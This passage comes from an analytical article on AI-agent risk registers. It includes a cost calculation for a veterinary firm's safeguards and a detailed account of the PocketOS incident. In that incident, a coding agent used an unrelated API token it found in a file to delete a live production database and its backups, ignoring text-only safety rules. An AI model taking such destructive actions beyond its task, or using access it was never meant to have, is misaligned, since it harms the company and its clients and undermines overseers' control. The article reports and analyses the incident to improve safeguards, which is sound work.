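| Approval for deletion | 0.2% | 300,000 | 10 hours | $720,000 | $1,440 |
| Both | 0.2% | 6,000 | 5 hours | $72,000 | $144 |

All 120 clinics are affected in every row. Expected harm in these figures is the same with either safeguard, but a firm with nine employees should still prefer the backups if it can have only one, because it might survive a $72,000 claim from its clients but probably not a $720,000 claim.

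Each result depends on an assumption that the firm can check. If engineers approve half of the mistaken deletions because they have stopped reading the requests, the expected harm with approval alone is $7,200. If nobody has tested the backups and a quarter of restores fail, the average loss is 0.75 × $72,000 + 0.25 × $720,000 = $234,000, and the expected harm with backups alone is $4,680.

How much each safeguard saves also depends on the order in which the firm adopts them. Whichever comes first saves $12,960 a year, and the other then saves only $1,296, so it may not be worth adding. The second safeguard is worth more if the first may fail. With the untested backups in place, for example, adding approval would save $4,212.

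### The PocketOS incident

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company. Car rental businesses use its software for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, and it was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the events on X the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. Their accounts give this chain:

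1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a mismatch in the login details.
2. It looked for an API token, a digital key that lets one program give orders to another, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete storage volumes, which PocketOS did not know.
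4. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume. The live database was on it.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
6. The backups attached to the volume disappeared from view as well. The newest copy that PocketOS could find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. Both accounts reproduce the command, so there is little doubt about what the agent did, but its reason is less certain. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents may write what seems likely to please the user. The agent's explanation fits the command, but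 a record of its reasoning from before the deletion would be better evidence, and Crane's post does not include one.

The harm extended to PocketOS's clients and their customers. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. These details come from Crane alone, but a founder with angry clients would have little reason to exaggerate the harm to them.

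Nobody has published the number of clients or the cost, and the length of the outage is unclear. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that it lasted more than 30 hours. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and by then the clients were already working again from the three-month-old copy. The complete outage may therefore have been shorter than 30 hours, while the clients went without their recent records for longer.

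Railway recovered the data from its own backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Farrant says it was Monday. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back, and Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), describes the recovery as apparently complete. Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from Cursor or Anthropic at that point.

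Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that restoring the data took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact. So most of the delay came before the repair started. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than a day later Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible.

Some summaries of the incident omit the recovery. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss" but does not mention that Railway restored the data. A team that collected incidents from such summaries would overstate the lasting harm.

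### Which safeguards failed

Crane blames both suppliers. Cursor instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. All of these rules were text for the model to follow, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

Crane also says that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but accepts that Railway's setup pages made it too easy to create a token for the whole account. Even so, a narrower token might not have protected the database. PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, presumably including those of its live services. A token limited to the live environment would still have given access to the live database unless Railway had also limited which operations the token allowed.

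Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane, relying on Railway's documentation, wrote that the backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters. Crane evidently did not know that those copies could help.

Critics on social media said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. That fairly describes what PocketOS intended, but the agent could read the file and the token in it worked, so deleting the live database was within its action-space.

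Railway (2026) has since changed its system so that volumes deleted through the API can be recovered for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already could be. This reduces the loss from a deletion without making one less likely. PocketOS could have recovered its volume this way, since it noticed the problem within minutes. The change would not help if nobody noticed a deletion for three days, or if an agent emptied the tables inside a database and left the volume in place.

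Crane asks for five changes across the industry. Three would make a deletion less likely: confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and rules that the connected systems enforce. The other two, separate backups and published recovery times, would reduce the loss.

### The incident and the register

The entry about the clinics anticipates the PocketOS incident fairly well. In both, an agent working on a test system deletes the live database, and the backups stored with it are no use to the firm. But some of the details differ:

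| Detail | Entry about the clinics | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to delete | The firm gave it to the agent. | The agent found a token in an unrelated file. |
| Harmed parties | Clinics | PocketOS, rental businesses and people collecting cars |
| Newest usable copy | Ten weeks old | Three months old, until Railway found its own |
| Time without recent records | Permanent, except for what staff can rebuild | Two or three days |

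The difference in permission matters most because it changes which safeguard works. The veterinary firm would naturally add its approval step to the cloud provider's control tool. An agent that found a token on the laptop could send its command straight to the provider, and no engineer would see a request for approval. The 0.2% in the calculation would then not apply, because it depends on every deletion passing through the approval step. The nightly copy at a second provider would still limit the loss, unless its password was in another file on the same laptop.

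The table of tools does include a warning, since the agent can read any file on the laptop. To understand the risk, somebody would have to search those files for working keys and test what each one allows. Reading the token's label would not be enough, because PocketOS thought the token was for managing domains.

The register also leaves out pet owners and their animals. Its entry names the clinics, but owners would arrive for appointments that nobody could find, and a sick animal might miss its medicine. These harms need a separate statement, because restoring the database on Monday does not help a dog that needed an injection on Saturday. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* similarly lists PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as harmed, but not the people waiting for cars. Its automatic classification puts the cause under "lack of capability or robustness", which leaves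 out the token and the backups.

The register is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the provider has no other copy. The firm can check this with a single email, which should also ask how quickly the provider would restore the copy and whom to call at a weekend. Nothing in the entry would have prompted the firm to think about billing clients whose accounts no longer exist.

### How far hindsight flatters the method

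The veterinary firm's register is weak evidence that the method works, because anyone who invents such an example after April 2026 can borrow from the incident. A fairer test is what PocketOS could have written down before the incident.

The general danger was well known. The deletion on Replit had happened nine months earlier, and Herb Sutter says in *Poll* that he had regularly been hearing from companies about agents that deleted live data. Some of the details were public too. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, concerns a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the website.

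A careful team could therefore have found that one command might delete both the database and its backups. The team would have been much less likely to connect this with a token for managing domains. The facts were available separately, and the connection between them looks obvious only because the agent combined them.

An entry such as "the agent deletes important data" would fit both PocketOS and the case in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, in which a coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. It is too vague to lead a firm to look for stray tokens or move its backups. The entry about the clinics deserves partial credit because it would have led PocketOS to keep a recent copy elsewhere, but probably not to block the command.

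The incident doesn't show whether 2% a year was a good estimate either. At that rate, a firm with no safeguards would have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a deletion, and its managers might well conclude that the register's estimate was too high. Firms that avoided serious harm because they kept separate backups seldom make the news, so the published cases can't show how often the method helps.

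Later incidents test a risk register somewhat more fairly, if the team dates it and does not edit it afterwards. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. A register written by PocketOS in May would very likely have listed the risk of such confusion. It is more useful to check whether the register would also have included an instruction for the developer to find out, before July, how much of the data the backups covered.
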